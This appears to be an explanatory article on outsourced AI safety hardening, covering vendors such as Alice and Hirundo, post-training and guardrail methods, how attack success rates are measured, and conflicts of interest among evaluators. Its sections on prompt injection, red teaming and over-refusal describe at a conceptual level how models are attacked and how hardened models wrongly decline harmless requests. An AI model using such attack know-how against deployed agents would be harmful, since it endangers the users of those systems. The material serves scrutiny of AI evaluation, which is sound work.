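# Outsourced safety hardening of AI models and who verifies the vendor's results

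## What hardening vendors sell, and who checks their work

Safety hardening means changing an AI model, or adding components around it, so that the system resists misuse, manipulation and harmful output. A model's developer, the organisation that trains it from scratch, normally does some of this before release. Other companies, known as hardening vendors, sell the work as a service. They retrain models they did not build, filter inputs and outputs, or attack a system to find its faults. Their usual customer is the deployer, the organisation that puts the model to use, such as a bank with a customer-service assistant. At the end of the job, the vendor generally offers a score, which it has quite often produced itself, as evidence that the work succeeded.

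Most of the models that vendors harden are large language models, which generate text, or agents, which are language models with access to tools such as a mailbox, a browser or a payroll system. Two common failures are jailbreaks, in which a user gets the model to do something its rules forbid, and prompt injections, in which malicious input overrides the model's instructions. The *AI Security Reference*, a glossary and product guide from Alice, a vendor based in New York and Tel Aviv, distinguishes direct injection, which comes from the user, from indirect injection, which is contained in outside content the model processes, such as an email.

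What a vendor can do depends on its access to the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves, and train it further. A closed model is available only through its developer's service, so a vendor must either work for the developer or build safeguards outside the model.

### One model from developer to deployer

Nemotron 3.5 Super VL is an open-weight model from the chip maker NVIDIA, which tests its models before release. For a related Nemotron model, NVIDIA lists four named test tools and datasets, plus its own test data on child safety and dehumanising content. One of the four is Garak, a scanner that tests how well a model withstands hostile prompts.

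Gray Swan, an outside AI safety startup, also tested the model for its public tracker of how models behave under attack. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, prompt injections compromised Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time within 15 attacks, the worst result in that test. A company that downloaded the model and built an agent on it without modifying the model would get roughly the same result.

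In October 2026 Alice announced that AI21 had retrained the model to resist indirect prompt injection. AI21 has trained language models since 2021 and now builds specialised ones for clients. Alice supplied the simulated workplaces for the training. It also built those simulations to measure the outcome, and it reported a gain of 41 points.

Finally, the deployer connects the hardened model to its own tools and data. Nobody earlier in the process has tested that combination, because it did not exist yet. In its documentation for Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA tells integrators that putting an original or fine-tuned model into a larger system requires additional testing with data from the actual use case.

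Auditors have names for these positions. In a first-party evaluation an organisation tests its own work, as NVIDIA does with Nemotron and as Alice and AI21 did with the retrained version. In a second-party evaluation the customer tests what it is buying. A third-party evaluation comes from a body that neither built, hardened nor bought the system. Gray Swan's test of NVIDIA's original model fits that description, although Gray Swan also develops benchmarks with NVIDIA. Outside tests of this sort are scarce. Most public data on model safety comes from developers, as iAfrica notes, and Snyk's *How We Evaluate Model Risk* complains of a lack of comprehensive third-party evaluation of models' security risks. (Snyk is a security vendor presenting its own evaluation, so it has a reason to find the gap.)

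### How the products work

Post-training is everything a developer or vendor does to a model after the first long training run on general text. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the technical report on a smaller model in NVIDIA's family, describes three methods, and Alice sells material for all of them.

Supervised fine-tuning works from examples. The trainer takes a prompt $x$ and the answer $y$ that the model ought to give, and adjusts the weights to reduce

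$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

which amounts to making each next piece of the good answer more probable, given the prompt and the pieces before it. In safety work $y$ is often a refusal. The trainer also needs harmless prompts that merely look dangerous, paired with helpful answers, or the model learns to turn away anything with an alarming word in it. In its published safety recipe NVIDIA has the target model, or a close relative, generate the answers itself. Presumably the aim is to shift the model's safety behaviour without dragging the rest of it towards some other model's habits.

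Preference training needs only comparisons. People, or another model, look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. From many such picks the trainer fits a reward model $r$, commonly by assuming that a judge prefers answer A to answer B with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}},$$

and then trains the language model to write answers that $r$ scores highly. When people do the picking, this is reinforcement learning from human feedback. It is useful for qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as tact.

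The third method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the judge with a program that checks what happened. This method is the closest to what Alice supplied to AI21. One of the products in Alice's *Train and Evaluate Safer, More Capable Agents* is a replica of an online seller's back office. The agent gets an ordinary task there, and the interface contains a hidden instruction meant to divert it. Automatic checks and scoring guides then establish whether the agent finished the task, kept to the safety policy and resisted the diversion. Those results become the reward, and the trainer adjusts the weights so that sequences of actions with a high reward become more likely. This process repeats many times. Scoring the task alongside the resistance is essential because an agent that does nothing resists every attack.

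Alice sells these environments for both training and evaluation. A customer can therefore measure how well the training went with the same environment that defined success during training.

Another approach is machine unlearning. Hirundo, which sells it, says that it analyses how data influences the model and then edits the weights directly to remove whatever produces the unwanted behaviour. Such methods generally look for the parts or patterns of internal activity that accompany a behaviour and then suppress them. In a March 2026 press release, Hirundo said one job took 17 minutes on NVIDIA's newer hardware and an hour on an older chip. It called this more than five times faster, but those times give a speedup of about 3.5. The company measures each model before and after with an NVIDIA evaluation tool. It also claims that the removal is permanent, but a before-and-after benchmark cannot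 support that claim, because a lower score means only that the behaviour turned up less often on the prompts tested, and the model may still be capable of it on others.

A guardrail filters a model's inputs and outputs without changing the model itself. The filter is often a small language model. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) is a typical example. It takes a prompt and, optionally, an image, the main model's response and the customer's written policy, and returns a label for the prompt and for the response. The deployer's software can then block prompts labeled unsafe before they reach the model, and responses labeled unsafe before they reach the user. Alice says its guardrail, WonderFence, does this in under 150 milliseconds.

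Vendors criticize each other's types of product. Hirundo says adversarial prompts routinely bypass guardrails, and Alice says the guardrails that come with AI platforms raise too many false alarms. Both are describing competitors, so neither claim is worth much as evidence. Deployers can combine the approaches. NVIDIA describes evaluating the model, post-training it, deploying the "hardened model", and then running it behind guardrails. The hardened model alone and the hardened model behind guardrails are different systems, so a score for one does not carry over to the other.

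Most of this work relies on adversarial training data. Alice draws on Rabbit Hole, a proprietary collection it has built over nearly a decade of tracking fraud, extremism and other abuse online. Alice's *Foundation Models, Fortified for Endurance* offers datasets written by people, generated by software or gathered from the internet. For Inflection AI, the maker of the conversational assistant Pi, Alice invented more than 20 personas and played them through long conversations. Some personas were vulnerable people with no bad intent, and others tried to manipulate the model. Inflection then fine-tuned another Nemotron model on the resulting data to make it less likely to flatter users or encourage unhealthy attachment.

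That exercise was also red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its faults. Specialists do it by hand, automated tools do it in bulk, and most vendors mix the two. Red teaming overlaps with producing training data, because a successful attack makes a good training example. When Alice (2026) announced its latest financing, an executive at Apax Digital, the fund that led the round, praised the company for a cycle in which it builds tests from attacks seen in the wild, uses the tests to tune its guardrails, and updates both based on behaviour in production. This is sensible engineering and probably improves the defences, but it also means that the tests and the training share a source, so a good result may reflect familiarity with Alice's attacks more than resistance to anyone else's.

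### What goes into a score

The usual headline number is the attack success rate, the share of test attacks that make the system do something it should not. Ten successes in 200 attacks is 5%. Testers count attempts differently, sometimes within one project. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds for its tests of chemical and biological misuse, whereas the prompt-injection figure for Nemotron is based on up to 15 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 15 would succeed is $1-0.9^{15}$, or about 79%. Real attempts are not independent, so this formula can't reliably convert published figures, but the size of the gap shows why a buyer can learn very little from a rate without knowing the number of attempts.

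A grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, also has to decide what counts as a success. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Simon Segal, 2026) describes how Alice tested eight leading models as office agents, running each through 147 scenarios three times. A jury of eight language models scored every run for security from 0 to 10, and a scenario counted as a failure if any of its three runs scored below 7.0. Lowering that threshold to 6 would reduce each failure rate or leave it the same, with no change to any model. NVIDIA graded its safety recipe partly with its own test set and judge model, and partly with an outside test and judge from the Allen Institute for AI, so readers at least have two graders to compare.

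Hardening commonly causes over-refusal, meaning that the system declines harmless requests. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. *Toward a safer future* (2026), from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, launched a public safety index that December. For this reason, the index scores both how reliably models refuse harmful requests and whether they still answer harmless ones. It combines four public evaluations with one that the company developed to test whether refusals withstand common adversarial techniques.

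### The market

A company could buy safety testing, fixes and follow-up tests from a single supplier, such as Alice. Alice started in 2018 as ActiveFence, policing abuse on large online platforms, and took its present name in January 2026. It sells model developers training data, red teaming, data for building guardrails, and simulated environments. It sells deployers WonderBuild, which attacks a system before launch, WonderFence, which filters it in use, and WonderCheck, which attacks it again periodically to check whether it has got worse. Its customer list includes Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta and NVIDIA.

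Alice has described its reach in two ways. *The "Secret Sauce" Protecting the Internet is Now Securing AI* (2026), the company's January announcement of its new name, claimed 7 of the world's 10 largest AI foundation models. By August the claim was 8 of the 10 leading AI model labs, though the August announcement names only Anthropic, Google and Cohere among the labs. The first figure counts models and the second counts labs, so the two do not show growth. "Works with" could also mean anything from one dataset to a long contract.

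Alice raised $140 million in August 2026, bringing its total funding to $280 million. It put its annual recurring revenue at close to $100 million, including its older platform business. Globes' *Israeli AI security co Alice raises $140m* (2026) cites unnamed sources for a valuation of $800 million and lists the security firm SentinelOne among the investors.

SentinelOne has also bought a specialist outright. Forrester counted eight such purchases by security firms in 18 months in *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, which dates from before November 2025. The table gives Forrester's values for these deals. Forrester labels only the Cisco figure as an estimate, but several others are approximate.

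| Buyer | Specialist | Value | Status of the figure | Purpose, according to Forrester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | $650 million | stated without qualification | launch an AI security product |
| Cisco | Robust Intelligence | about $500 million | labelled an estimate | model validation |
| Cato Networks | Aim Security | $300–350 million | a range | AI governance |
| Check Point | Lakera | about $300 million | approximate | guardrails for models and agents |
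| CrowdStrike | Pangea | $260 million | stated without qualification | AI detection and response |
| SentinelOne | Prompt Security | about $250 million | approximate | monitoring staff use of generative AI |
| F5 | CalypsoAI | $180 million | stated without qualification | defences at the point of use |
| Tenable | Apex Security | about $105 million | approximate | risk management for AI systems |

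Acquisitions continued in 2026, but shifted towards companies that secure agents and browsers. Curry (2026), in *Cybersecurity M&A Targets AI Agents and Browser Security*, reports that Palo Alto Networks spent $400 million on Koi, which monitors connections to AI tools on employees' machines, and also bought Portkey, which controls the traffic between agents and models. CrowdStrike agreed to pay around $400 million for the browser-security company Seraphic, and Check Point bought three small Israeli firms. In May, Akamai agreed to buy LayerX, another AI and browser security company, for roughly $205 million, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*. Few of these deals involve hardening in the strict sense of altering a model. OpenAI, a model developer, also said in March that it was acquiring Promptfoo, whose tools test models and agents for faults.

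Forrester presents the consolidation as good news for heads of security, who will get model scanning, filtering and agent controls inside platforms they already use. This is convenient, but deployers now have fewer independent specialists to ask for a second opinion on their guardrails, and the testing tool that comes with a platform belongs to the company that sold the guardrails.

### Why customers buy, and why they seldom check

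Customers hire outside vendors for expertise, threat data and speed. Very few organisations employ people who know how child abusers disguise their requests, or what fraud looks like in dozens of languages. Fewer still have years of recorded attacks to train on. Alice offers turnaround in days or weeks, and Berger (2025) writes in *How Alice Helps Amazon Build Safer Models* that Alice cut the time for red teaming Amazon's Nova models from weeks to hours. These are all a seller's claims about itself, but the basic argument is plausible, since Amazon trains its own models and still hired outside help.

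The same shortages make it hard for the customer to check the result. A company that could write good attacks in-house would have had much less need for a vendor. The customer could ask for the vendor's attacks, but the vendor may not want to share its main asset. The customer could also use public tests, but the vendor may have trained on them, deliberately or not. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private for this reason. Checking is harder still for agents, because a proper test needs a simulated office with working tools, records and tasks, which is expensive to build.

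Careful readers can catch some errors in a vendor's results without running any tests. For example, in Alice's write-up of its office benchmark, Cohen and Simon Segal give the updated failure rate of Claude Opus 4.8 as 0.17 in the text and 0.24 in the table. But careful reading does not show whether a grader is too lenient or a test resembles the training too closely.

Shared tests could reduce the checking each buyer has to do. In December 2026 NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of risk definitions, evaluations and post-training tools that it developed with Microsoft and other firms. Its definitions also feed into the Artificial Analysis index. But Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* lists Hirundo, Scale AI and Cisco as contributors, so companies that sell hardening or guardrails are helping to write the tests. These companies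 know the subject, but they can also use the results to sell their products.

A deployer has less evidence than that for the retrained Nemotron model. Gray Swan's 94.3% figure is for NVIDIA's original model. Alice and AI21 reported the improvement themselves, and their announcement names no outside body that repeated the test. Alice has good reason to want the training to work, though it may well have measured the results honestly. But if the same company supplied the training, the attacks and the scoring rules, it is unclear who could discover an error in the score.

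## Turning a vendor's claim into one that can be tested

On its website, Alice calls the retrained Nemotron model "41 points more resilient and matching frontier models, with capability intact". Nobody could prove this wrong, because Alice doesn't specify what the points measure, which attacks it used or which capabilities it checked. A buyer can make such a claim testable by fitting it into a statement with seven parts:

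> *Model version*, running in *surrounding system* and attacked by *attacker* with *test set*, failed X% of the time according to *grader*. *Baseline* failed Y% of the time under the same conditions. Hardening changed *measure of usefulness* from A to B.

Any blank that the vendor's published material can't fill becomes a question for the vendor.

### What each part has to pin down

The claim must identify the model version precisely enough for someone else to load the same model, which usually means giving the full name, the size and a date or version number. The surrounding system includes the deployer's standing instructions, the tools the model can use and any guardrail.

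The statement should specify what the attacker controls (the whole conversation or only one incoming email, for example), whether they know about the defence, and how many attempts they get. A seller could truthfully advertise very different attack success rates for the same model, depending on the number of attempts allowed. When Gray Swan tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with strong prompt injections, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals but still falls*.

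The choice of attacks can also change the result. In a technical report from Wharton, the style of the injected text by itself changed its effect more than twofold on leading models and as much as sixfold on the weaker GPT-4o mini. The effect on the leading models was small whatever the style. A vendor that happens to test with the less effective style will seem to have the better product. The buyer therefore needs to see the test set, or at least a description of it, and to know who wrote it and whether the vendor trained on any of it.

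Graders also make mistakes. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new training dataset teaches AI models which instructions to trust* reports that OpenAI replaced error-prone language-model judges with short scripts in IH-Challenge, a dataset for teaching models whose instructions take priority. Scripts suit questions with a definite answer, such as whether an agent sent a file. For vaguer questions, a vendor still needs a person or a model to do the grading, and it should say which it used.

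A claim is also easier to check when the tester publishes counts. The consultancy Thoughtworks adapted a Nemotron model for legal work and had a judge from another model family compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. The judge preferred the adapted model in 112 of 163 comparisons, or 69%. Thoughtworks reported a 75% win rate, probably because it left out ties, which is common practice. Readers can notice the difference only because Thoughtworks published the counts.

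The baseline should be whatever the buyer would otherwise run. For many buyers this is the original model with a free guardrail and sensible instructions, which is harder to beat than the original model alone.

Finally, a defence can make a model less useful in ways that ordinary tests miss. Most evaluations check whether the model obeyed the injected instruction and whether it still did its job. *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (University of Illinois, 2026) argues that a model can pass both checks and still lose legitimate content. The university's *SecFid* figures cover 574 cases in which an undefended model had obeyed the attacker. One defence, SecAlign, scored 99.3% for security but dropped the suspicious text altogether in 37% of cases. Another, Defensive Tokens, scored 98.1% and dropped it in 60%. If an insurer's agent leaves passages out of a claimant's letter, the insurer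 has a problem even though no attack succeeded.

### Points and percentages

The following example is invented. A vendor hardens a model for an insurer and tests it with 300 attack prompts, using each prompt once. The original model fails on 135 of them (45%) and the hardened model fails on 12 (4%). The vendor can describe the improvement as an absolute reduction,

$$45\% - 4\% = 41 \text{ percentage points},$$

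or as a relative reduction, which compares the fall with the starting value:

$$\frac{135-12}{135} \approx 91\%.$$

The two figures resemble Alice's 41 points and Hirundo's advertised 90.8%, but the vendors' results may not have been similar. A 90.8% reduction could take a model from 50% to 4.6%, or from 5% to under 0.5%. A buyer might well pay for the first reduction but not the second.

An absolute reduction is just as hard to interpret without the starting rate. Gray Swan's attacks on the original Nemotron succeeded 94.3% of the time, and a 41-point fall would leave attacks succeeding more than half the time. This is only an illustration, because Gray Swan allowed 15 attacks and Alice hasn't said how many it allowed. The starting model also matters, because one that fails 12% of the time can't improve by 41 points, however good the vendor is. A vendor that wants a large absolute gain therefore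 has a reason to start with a weak model.

### Four published claims

Hirundo reported its 90.8% reduction in prompt injections on Gemma 3 12B IT, an open-weight model from Google. Enkrypt AI (2025), which sells red teaming and guardrails, announced that it had cut the overall risk of a DeepSeek R1 model by 47%. NVIDIA reported that its safety recipe, a public set of data, tests and training methods, improved content safety by 6% and security resilience by 7%. The table compares what these companies and Alice disclosed in making their claims.

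| | Alice and AI21 | Hirundo | Enkrypt AI | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gemma 3 12B IT | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | missing |
| Surrounding system | simulated workplaces; guardrails missing | missing | apparently the model alone | apparently the model alone |
| Attacker | hides instructions in content the agent reads; attempts missing | missing | missing | hostile prompts from Garak; attempts missing |
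| Test set | missing | PurpleLlama; version missing | the company's own red teaming | two named datasets, plus Garak |
| Author of the test | Alice | Meta | Enkrypt AI | NVIDIA and the Allen Institute for AI |
| Grader | missing | missing; Hirundo ran NVIDIA's tool | Enkrypt AI's own scoring | judge models from NVIDIA and the Allen Institute, plus Garak |
| Baseline | original model; rate missing | original model; rate missing | distilled model before retraining | unnamed model, at 88% and 56% |
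| Cost in usefulness | "capability intact"; no figure | average change of +0.4% | MMLU-Pro score up from 44.71 to 46.43 | no measurable loss of accuracy; no figure |

Alice's claims give a buyer the least to test. The press announcement described the retrained model as "competing with" OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, and the website made the stronger claim that it was "matching frontier models". Neither claim establishes how safe the model is without GPT-6.1 Sol's score on the same test. When Cohen and Simon Segal re-tested newer models on Alice's office benchmark, GPT 5.6 still failed 38% of scenarios, so a model could match a leading competitor and remain easy to attack.

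Alice also published no usefulness figure for AI21's model, which is odd because its environments already record whether the agent finished its task. In the same announcement, Alice reported that Inflection's model refused unnecessarily 1.6% of the time, so it presumably has comparable numbers for AI21's. AI21's chief executive said the company trained on traces of real attacks that Alice had observed, and a buyer should ask whether the final test used different ones.

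Hirundo deserves credit for naming an exact model and using public tests that other people wrote. Anyone with the edited model could rerun the same prompts from PurpleLlama, Meta's collection of safety tools and tests, provided Hirundo specified the version. But a vendor can adjust its method until its score on a public test improves. Hirundo calls NVIDIA's evaluation software an "independent, automated measurement layer", but Hirundo chose the benchmarks, ran them and decided which results to announce.

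Hirundo's headline figures are also more flattering than its detailed results. The "up to 91%" reduction for prompt injections comes from Gemma, while the reduction for OpenAI's GPT OSS was 60%. Hirundo doesn't say which of the two sizes of GPT OSS it edited. It also claims a 95% reduction in bias in its headline, but the two bias results it lists are 43% and 53%. The average change of +0.4% in Gemma's usefulness could hide a sharp fall on one benchmark if the model improved on others.

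Enkrypt AI reported a composite score, which combines several kinds of risk into one number. After retraining, toxicity fell by 57%, insecure code by 77%, harmful information by 99% and the risk of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by 69%. Overall risk nevertheless fell by only 47%. Suppose the composite is a weighted sum, $R=\sum_i w_i r_i$, where $r_i$ is the original score for one kind of risk, $w_i$ is its positive weight and $d_i$ is its relative reduction. The overall reduction is then

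$$\sum_i \frac{w_i r_i}{R}\,d_i,$$

an average of the individual reductions, so it can't be smaller than all of them. At least one risk that Enkrypt AI didn't list must have fallen by less than 47%, or even risen. Bias is a candidate, since the company says it is still working on it. Prompt injection is another, because Enkrypt AI set out to strengthen the model against it and gave no separate result.

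Enkrypt AI attributes its definition of overall risk to a framework from NIST, the US standards institute. That framework gives guidance on managing risk but no formula for a single score, so Enkrypt AI presumably chose the weights. In a later guide to running the model on Amazon's cloud, Enkrypt AI (2025) restated the same 47% as "47% fewer harmful responses". This is a different claim, because a composite risk score can fall by 47% while the number of harmful responses falls by a very different amount.

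The baseline was also fairly weak. Enkrypt AI retrained a small Llama model that DeepSeek had already trained on the output of its much larger R1, a process called distillation. Enkrypt AI says that distillation gave smaller models the ability to reason at the expense of safety. Some of the 47% may therefore come from restoring safety that distillation had removed. Comparing the result with Meta's own chat version of the small Llama would help show how much.

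Enkrypt AI released the retrained model's weights, which are more useful for checking its claims than any percentage it reported. An outsider can download the original and retrained models and test both. They might start by checking whether the retrained model refuses more harmless requests, because Enkrypt AI used 51,000 prompts to teach it to "say no", and the company's MMLU-Pro result comes from an exam-style test that doesn't measure such refusals.

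NVIDIA gives the rates before and after, so readers can see that its "6%" is a rise of six percentage points, from 88% to 94% safe. The unsafe share fell from 12% to 6%, which NVIDIA could have advertised as 50% fewer unsafe answers. However, it gives one figure for two test sets with different judges, so readers can't tell whether the improvement was as large under the Allen Institute's judge as under NVIDIA's own.

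The security score, which rose from 56% to 63%, is harder to interpret. NVIDIA defines it as the percentage of Garak's probes, or types of attack, on which the model performs above average, not the percentage of attacks it resists. A model could beat the average on a probe and still fail most of the attacks in it. The score could also change without any change to the model if NVIDIA calculated the average from a different group of models. NVIDIA has published the recipe as a notebook that others can run, but they would have to guess which base model produced these results.

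A company can disclose much more than this. *Meta SecAlign* (2025) presents an open-weight model hardened against prompt injection, along with its complete training recipe, and reports results on seven security benchmarks and nine for usefulness. The developers ran these tests themselves, but outsiders have what they need to repeat the work. A vendor whose business depends on secret training data won't publish its whole recipe, but it could publish the failure rates, the number of attempts and the name of the grader without giving much away.

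### What the buyer still does not know

Suppose the vendor in the invented example advertises "91% fewer successful attacks", and gives the insurer its counts on request. The insurer can then write:

> The hardened model failed on 12 of 300 attack prompts, each used once. The original model failed on 135 of the same prompts. The vendor wrote the prompts and graded the answers.

This is already more informative than most of the published claims above, but the insurer still does not know:

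- which version of the model the vendor tested, and whether the test included the insurer's own tools, instructions and guardrail;
- whether the attacks took the new defence into account, and how often an attacker would succeed by the tenth attempt;
- how closely the 300 prompts resemble the vendor's training data;
- whether another grader would also count 12 failures;
- how the original model would have done behind a free guardrail;
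- how many ordinary claims the hardened model now refuses, or processes with passages missing;
- what happened in the 12 failures, since a rude reply and a payment to a fraudster count the same;
- how much the result would change with another 300 prompts, purely by chance.

The vendor could answer several of these questions from its own records, including those about the model version and what happened in each failure. If it refuses, the insurer should treat those parts of the claim as unsupported. The questions about repeated attempts and the insurer's own tools probably require a new test, because the vendor used each prompt only once and may never have had access to the insurer's system.

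## Finding the conflicts of interest behind a result

The insurer in the invented example knows that the vendor wrote the attack prompts and graded the answers, but it can't tell whether this inflated the score. Someone has a conflict of interest when they judge a result that they also stand to gain from. A conflict doesn't prove that the finding is biased, and plenty of people with conflicts report honestly. But it is a good reason to look harder at the decisions that person could have made in their own favour, perhaps without noticing.

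### Grading one's own training

Most of those decisions are small. Suppose the vendor's hardened model fails 20 of 300 attacks. The engineers read the 20 failures, blame six on a broken tool or an ambiguous prompt, and drop those six items. The failure rate falls from 6.7% to 4.8% (14 of 294). Each deletion is defensible, but nobody reads the 280 passes with the same care, and a broken tool can also stop an attack that would otherwise have worked.

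Choosing between versions has a similar effect. Suppose the vendor trains five versions of a model, each of which would fail 5% of the time in the long run. In a test of 300 attacks, chance alone makes the measured rate vary, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05\times 0.95}{300}}\approx 1.3 \text{ percentage points}.$$

If the five results vary independently, the lowest will average about 3.5%. A vendor that sells the best-scoring version and quotes its score reports the test accurately, but a buyer who repeats the test with new attacks should expect 5%.

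Alice and AI21 trained a model and then measured it in simulations from the same supplier. Any company in that position faces the temptation to drop awkward test items or pick a version that scored well by luck. Nothing in their announcement suggests that they did either, but a reader can't rule it out. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, said of the general practice that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. She argued that this can bias evaluations and produce results that don't hold outside the test setting.

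### Selling both the diagnosis and the cure

Enkrypt AI and Alice both sell red teaming and guardrails. Such companies win customers by finding faults before the sale and keep them by finding few afterwards. Their headline figure is usually the difference between the two results, so they benefit from a harsh first test and a lenient second one. This bias can arise without anyone cheating, because a team preparing a sales pitch may keep attacking until it finds something alarming, while the team testing the finished product stops at the deadline. The buyer can guard against this by insisting on the same attacks, number of attempts and grader in both tests.

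Financial auditing has long had this problem. Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, earned about as much from consulting for Enron as from auditing it. After Enron collapsed, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars audit firms from selling certain other services to the listed companies they audit. For example, an auditor can't also do a client's bookkeeping or design its financial information systems, because it would then be checking its own work. Accounting researchers have reached mixed results on whether consulting fees generally made audits worse, but Congress's reasoning doesn't depend on every conflicted audit being bad, since investors can't tell which ones are.

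AI evaluation has no such ban, and one of its most prominent arrangements would raise the same question. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture for an embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside a developer with access to internal material. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that Accenture also has a contract with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. An alarming finding could make those tools harder to sell. The two companies' press releases didn't mention the potential conflict. Accenture may well keep its assessors separate from the team promoting the tools, but readers of its findings would need to know how.

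### Ownership by a developer, or by its rival

Promptfoo makes software that automatically attacks AI applications to find leaks, jailbreaks and misuse of tools. On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying the company. OpenAI says more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies trust Promptfoo's products. OpenAI plans to build the tests into Frontier, its platform for running AI "coworkers", and to continue developing the open-source version.

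A bank might use Promptfoo to choose between an OpenAI model and a Google model. OpenAI could gain an advantage without rigging anything. If most bug reports come from Frontier customers, the engineers will tend to fix false alarms on OpenAI's models first. OpenAI's researchers can also see new attacks early and train against them. Or the bias could work against OpenAI, because a team that sees more of its failures may write more attacks that exploit them. Because the code is open, the bank can compare the tests from before and after the sale, which gives it some protection. It has less protection inside Frontier, where one company supplies the platform, the tests and perhaps the model.

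Ownership can also change after a buyer has checked it. When Scale AI announced a partnership with the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, it said the government would create benchmarks and "independent entities" would run the tests. Scale was to be one of them. It already sold training data to model developers, and Meta, which develops models itself, later bought a large stake in Scale. No published evidence shows that Meta influenced a test. But a rival of Meta would reasonably hesitate to give Scale an unreleased model, and a buyer comparing Meta's models with others would want to know the date of each test.

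The same arrangement let developers decide whether to share their results with the institute. A developer could therefore improve its public record without the evaluator's help by commissioning several tests and sharing only the good results.

A rival's stake in an assessor creates the opposite temptation, because the rival could gain from harsh findings about its competitor. Goodfire, which builds tools for inspecting the inner workings of AI models, took an investment from Anthropic in April 2025, and OpenAI named it as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Bak-Coleman (2026) discusses the case in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, a critique of one set of rules for evaluators. He acknowledges that the public announcements establish the investment and the assessment agreement, but not whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The announcements also don't establish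 that Anthropic still holds the shares. Such a conflict would, if anything, make a good result for OpenAI more believable and a bad one less so.

### Writing the benchmark

OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, and had access to many of the problems. Epoch disclosed the funding only around the time OpenAI announced a record score on the benchmark. This doesn't mean that OpenAI trained on the problems, but even without training on them, a developer with access can learn which topics and formats to practise, which gives it an advantage over competitors. Because the disclosure came late, people who had already accepted the score as an outside measurement had to reconsider it.

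Scale AI lists several benchmarks that its research lab helped write, including WMDP, which measures dangerous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity, and Humanity's Last Exam, which it created with the Center for AI Safety. Vendors that help write a benchmark, as Hirundo and Cisco did with NVIDIA's Model Risk Bench, know which attacks their own products handle well, and they can sincerely believe those attacks are the important ones.

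A firm that evaluates others can also write the rules for evaluators. AIQA Global (2026), which rates how well organisations govern their AI, published six principles for judging any such rating firm, itself included. The first is that raters must be free of "commercial or governance entanglement" with the organisations they evaluate. In the same press release, AIQA introduces its first commercial client, a law firm. Whether a paying client counts as an entanglement depends on how one reads the principle.

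### Hope of future access, contracts and jobs

Evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who wrote two laws on AI auditors, considers this a potential conflict, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). An evaluator that wants another contract is unlikely to invent a good result, but it can favor the client in milder ways, such as describing evidence as "some" when "strong" would be fair, accepting a short deadline without complaint, or leaving out the topic the client is most sensitive about.

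An evaluator that refuses payment can still have a conflict of interest. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, takes no payment for its work, but AI companies give it model access and tokens, which are credits for using the models. METR uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR has disclosed that free use and access to unreleased models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies", NPR reports.

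In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied this dependence using documents from twelve African evaluation projects carried out between 2022 and 2025. They recorded separately who designed each evaluation and who controlled the computing power, data, funding and model access it needed. Credits from a provider counted as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider can withdraw them, whereas philanthropic grants counted as the evaluator's own. Evaluators who designed the work but didn't control those resources never achieved more than partial independence. The sample is small, and the result follows to some extent from how the framework defines independence. The distinction is still useful to a buyer, because an outside tester may choose every attack and yet be unable to repeat the test next year if the vendor closes its account.

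The staff who run a test can have conflicts of interest too. Someone who owns shares in a vendor stands to lose money if its product fails, and someone who hopes to work there won't want to embarrass a future manager. An evaluator on METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research was in talks with Anthropic about a job, which METR disclosed. Anthropic had invited the assessment and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

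It is hard to tell which way such a tie would have pushed the result. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities about twice as fast as a year earlier, which might please investors but alarm people worried about safety. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR "had complete independence to form their own conclusions", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also accepted that Anthropic's heavy redactions make METR's work harder to check. The finding may be sound, but the redactions mean outsiders have to take more of it on trust.

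Fear about jobs can also affect the people who give an evaluator information. OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026, and two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and cites violations of its policies on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of those two employees says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, even an unbiased evaluator would hear less about what went wrong.

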